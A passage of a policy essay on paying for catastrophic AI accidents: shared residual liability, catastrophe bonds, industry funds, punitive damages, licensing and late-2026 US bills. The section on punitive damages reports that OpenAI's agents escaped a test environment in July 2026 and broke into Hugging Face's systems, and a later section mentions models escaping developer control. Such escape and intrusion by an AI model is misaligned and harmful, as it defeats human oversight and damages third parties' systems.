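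The evidence from nuclear inspections is more encouraging. Trout recounts how INPO, the operators' inspection body, got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by taking warnings that had been ignored to the company's board and the NRC. An adviser to INPO writes in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that industries police themselves partly because they fear stricter regulation, but doubts that the American government can still make that threat credible.

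A mutual also needs competitors to agree on common rules. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opposes giving AI companies an antitrust exemption or a role in writing regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. His objection has some weight against a mutual that could raise a small competitor's premium or refuse to insure it.

### Making competitors pay the rest

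Under shared residual liability, the responsible developer pays until its money runs out, and its competitors owe the remainder. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would provide more money for victims and make developers less inclined to race, because each would gain from helping the others avoid accidents. Developers might then form a mutual insurer to protect themselves, as many large American law firms have done.

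This design could improve safety considerably. Suppose six developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident, and each can pay $15 billion itself. After an accident, the other five split the remaining $85 billion, so each owes $17 billion. The safety programme used earlier costs each company $200 million a year and halves its risk. If all six adopt it, each saves an expected $75 million a year on its own accidents and $85 million on those of each of its five competitors, or $500 million in total. Because this exceeds the programme's cost, all six would vote to make it compulsory.

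However, a $17 billion bill might bankrupt some of the surviving developers, and a government that considers AI essential to national security would probably not let one accident put several developers out of business. Developers that expect a rescue have less reason to monitor one another.

A cap would make the debt easier to collect. If it matched the present nuclear levy, which totals about $15 billion, each of the five survivors would owe $3 billion. At that level the safety programme would save each company only $150 million a year, so the companies would vote against it. In this example the levy must be at least $5 billion per company for the programme to pay for itself.

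Legislators would also have to decide which companies belong to the pool. If they included every start-up, a small company could owe billions for someone else's accident. But victims of models that anyone can download would get nothing from the pool if it excluded the developers of those models.

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that catastrophe bonds could cover the gap left by insurers and push developers to adopt stricter safety standards. A developer that investors considered dangerous would have to pay them more.

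The bonds are an expensive way to raise money, because investors must deposit the full amount in advance. If investors want an extra 5% a year for bearing a 1% yearly risk, $85 billion of bonds costs $4.25 billion a year, five times the expected loss. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market, according to Trout and colleagues.

AI bonds may be harder to sell than hurricane bonds, which appeal to investors partly because storms have little to do with share prices. Trout and colleagues report that AI companies account for roughly three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT's launch. An AI catastrophe could therefore wipe out an investor's bonds and shares at the same time.

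The bond contract also needs a clear test of when investors lose their money. A storm bond can use wind speed, but AI accidents have no equivalent measure. If the test were the size of accepted claims, courts might take years to determine it. Trout and colleagues also doubt that bond prices would reveal much about AI risk, because developers know far more than investors do, so someone would still have to inspect the models.

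### Raising $100 billion in five years

An industry fund of $100 billion would take five years to build at $20 billion a year, ignoring interest. In autumn 2026, press reports put OpenAI's annual revenue at nearly $70 billion and Anthropic's at more than $65 billion. Together, the two companies would have to contribute about 15% of their combined revenue of roughly $135 billion each year. These revenue figures are unaudited run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year, and they do not account for expenses.

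The fund would be expensive even if the developers could afford it. If each developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident, expected claims are $2 billion a year. Once the fund is full, the developers forgo $6 billion a year, assuming as before that they could earn six percentage points more by investing in their own businesses.

A $15 billion fund with a federal credit line for the next $85 billion would be much cheaper. Filling the fund in five years would take $3 billion a year. A fee covering the full expected cost of the credit line, assuming the industry never repaid the government, would add $1.7 billion a year. The total is about 3.5% of the two companies' revenue. On these assumptions, developers can afford to pay for a federal guarantee, so there is little need to give them one for free. The 1% risk is only an illustration, so a higher fee might be appropriate.

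An accident could also happen before the fund is full. With two developers and a 1% annual risk each, the chance of at least one accident in five years is nearly 10%. If one happened after two annual contributions, the fund would pay $40 billion, and a post-event levy would have to raise the other $60 billion.

If the responsible company is bankrupt, the surviving company owes the entire levy. Spread over five years, the levy would be $12 billion a year, or 18% of the surviving company's revenue if the two companies are the same size. If the accident also halves that revenue, the share rises to 36%.

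Other creditors would want the same money. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel comes to about $41 billion a year. Half of $65 billion in revenue is $32.5 billion, which would not cover that, even before staff, interest or the levy. A law could make suppliers wait until victims have been paid, but suppliers would then charge developers more or ask for payment in advance.

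The levy would be more dependable if Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also belonged to the pool, because they have large businesses outside AI, much as the Japanese utilities that helped pay for Fukushima had other income. They would reasonably object to paying most of the bill for a smaller competitor's accident. They are more likely to accept a levy the size of the nuclear one, which five surviving members could cover by paying about $430 million a year each for seven years. That would be a useful middle layer of compensation, but it would leave most of a $100 billion accident uncovered.

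### Punitive damages before the disaster

Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages to make AI developers pay for the risk of disasters that could not be compensated. A court would award the damages after a smaller accident whose cause could also have led to such a disaster, because that may be its last chance to charge the developer for the risk.

Suppose a fault in a model's safeguards creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cause $10 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The same fault causes a $50 million accident about once a decade. If a court adds $10 billion to the damages for each accident, the developer expects to pay an average of $1 billion a year for the risk of the disaster, and has a reason to spend up to that amount fixing the fault.

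Punitive damages require neither a fund nor a new agency, and they give developers an incentive to take any precaution that works, including one no regulator has thought of. A pool that paid these damages could weaken that incentive, unless it passed the cost on to the developer through higher contributions.

The arithmetic works only if smaller accidents are fairly frequent. If they happened once in 50 years, the extra damages would have to be $50 billion, and a developer with $15 billion could not pay. Trout also doubts that there are enough smaller harms that reliably indicate the larger danger. That objection has weakened since he wrote in 2024. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A court considering that incident could at least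 ask what a more capable group of agents might have done.

Trout's legal objection, that such awards may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, is harder to answer. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be acceptable, and $10 billion is 200 times $50 million. Trout also expects courts' estimates to vary so widely that developers may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in better safeguards.

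### The case for licensing

A Common Dreams article argues that insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It concludes that only prevention would help if the harm were human extinction. It proposes a public authority that would license developers, have independent experts test models before release, and be able to stop a dangerous model. The article also calls for liability and financial backstops, so it treats licensing as compatible with a compensation pool.

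Trout's indemnity fee can in principle reflect the risk of extinction, because developers pay it in advance. If the government valued each of 340 million American lives at $10 million, extinction would cost the United States alone $3.4 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million yearly chance would then justify a fee of $3.4 billion a year, but a one-in-10,000 chance would justify $340 billion, about two and a half times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A fee that large would amount to a ban, which a regulator could impose directly without claiming to know the probability so precisely.

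The difficulty is deciding what a model must do to pass. The American government came close to licensing AI in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. At the time, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House official, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. He argued that officials would keep refusing approval without a safety standard.

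That is a good argument for publishing the standards and hiring people who understand the technology. It is a weaker argument against licensing itself, because an insurer or a mutual would also need to know which precautions work. Licensing can still fail to prevent an accident, and the victims of a survivable one would then need money. The nuclear industry has both a licensing authority and a compensation scheme.

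### Policy in late 2026

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that liability law would work better. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen to those that refused.

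Legal experts told Eastland that existing product liability and cybersecurity laws may be too weak, and few precedents establish how to divide responsibility between an AI developer and a business using its model.

Several proposals in Congress would make developers easier to sue:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on 7 October.
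- The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). A business using the system could ask a court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, notes the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
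- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents if they knew, or had reason to know, of the danger and failed to take reasonable precautions.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

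The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has also published a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence.

These changes could increase the number of valid claims without adding much money to pay them. The AI LEAD Act's solvency condition helps a little, because it may give victims another business to sue when the developer is insolvent.

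Other proposals focus on prevention. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the House FRONTIER Act, from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework on the same day as Trahan's liability draft.

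Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which would let a federal judge stop a model that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused harm on that scale.

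Published accounts of these proposals mention no industry compensation fund and no federal reinsurance or guarantee for AI losses. The Hindustan Times reports that some AI industry officials have asked for a federal liability backstop. In mid-October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted that Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections. In early November, Anthropic's bill was still a private draft competing with several others.
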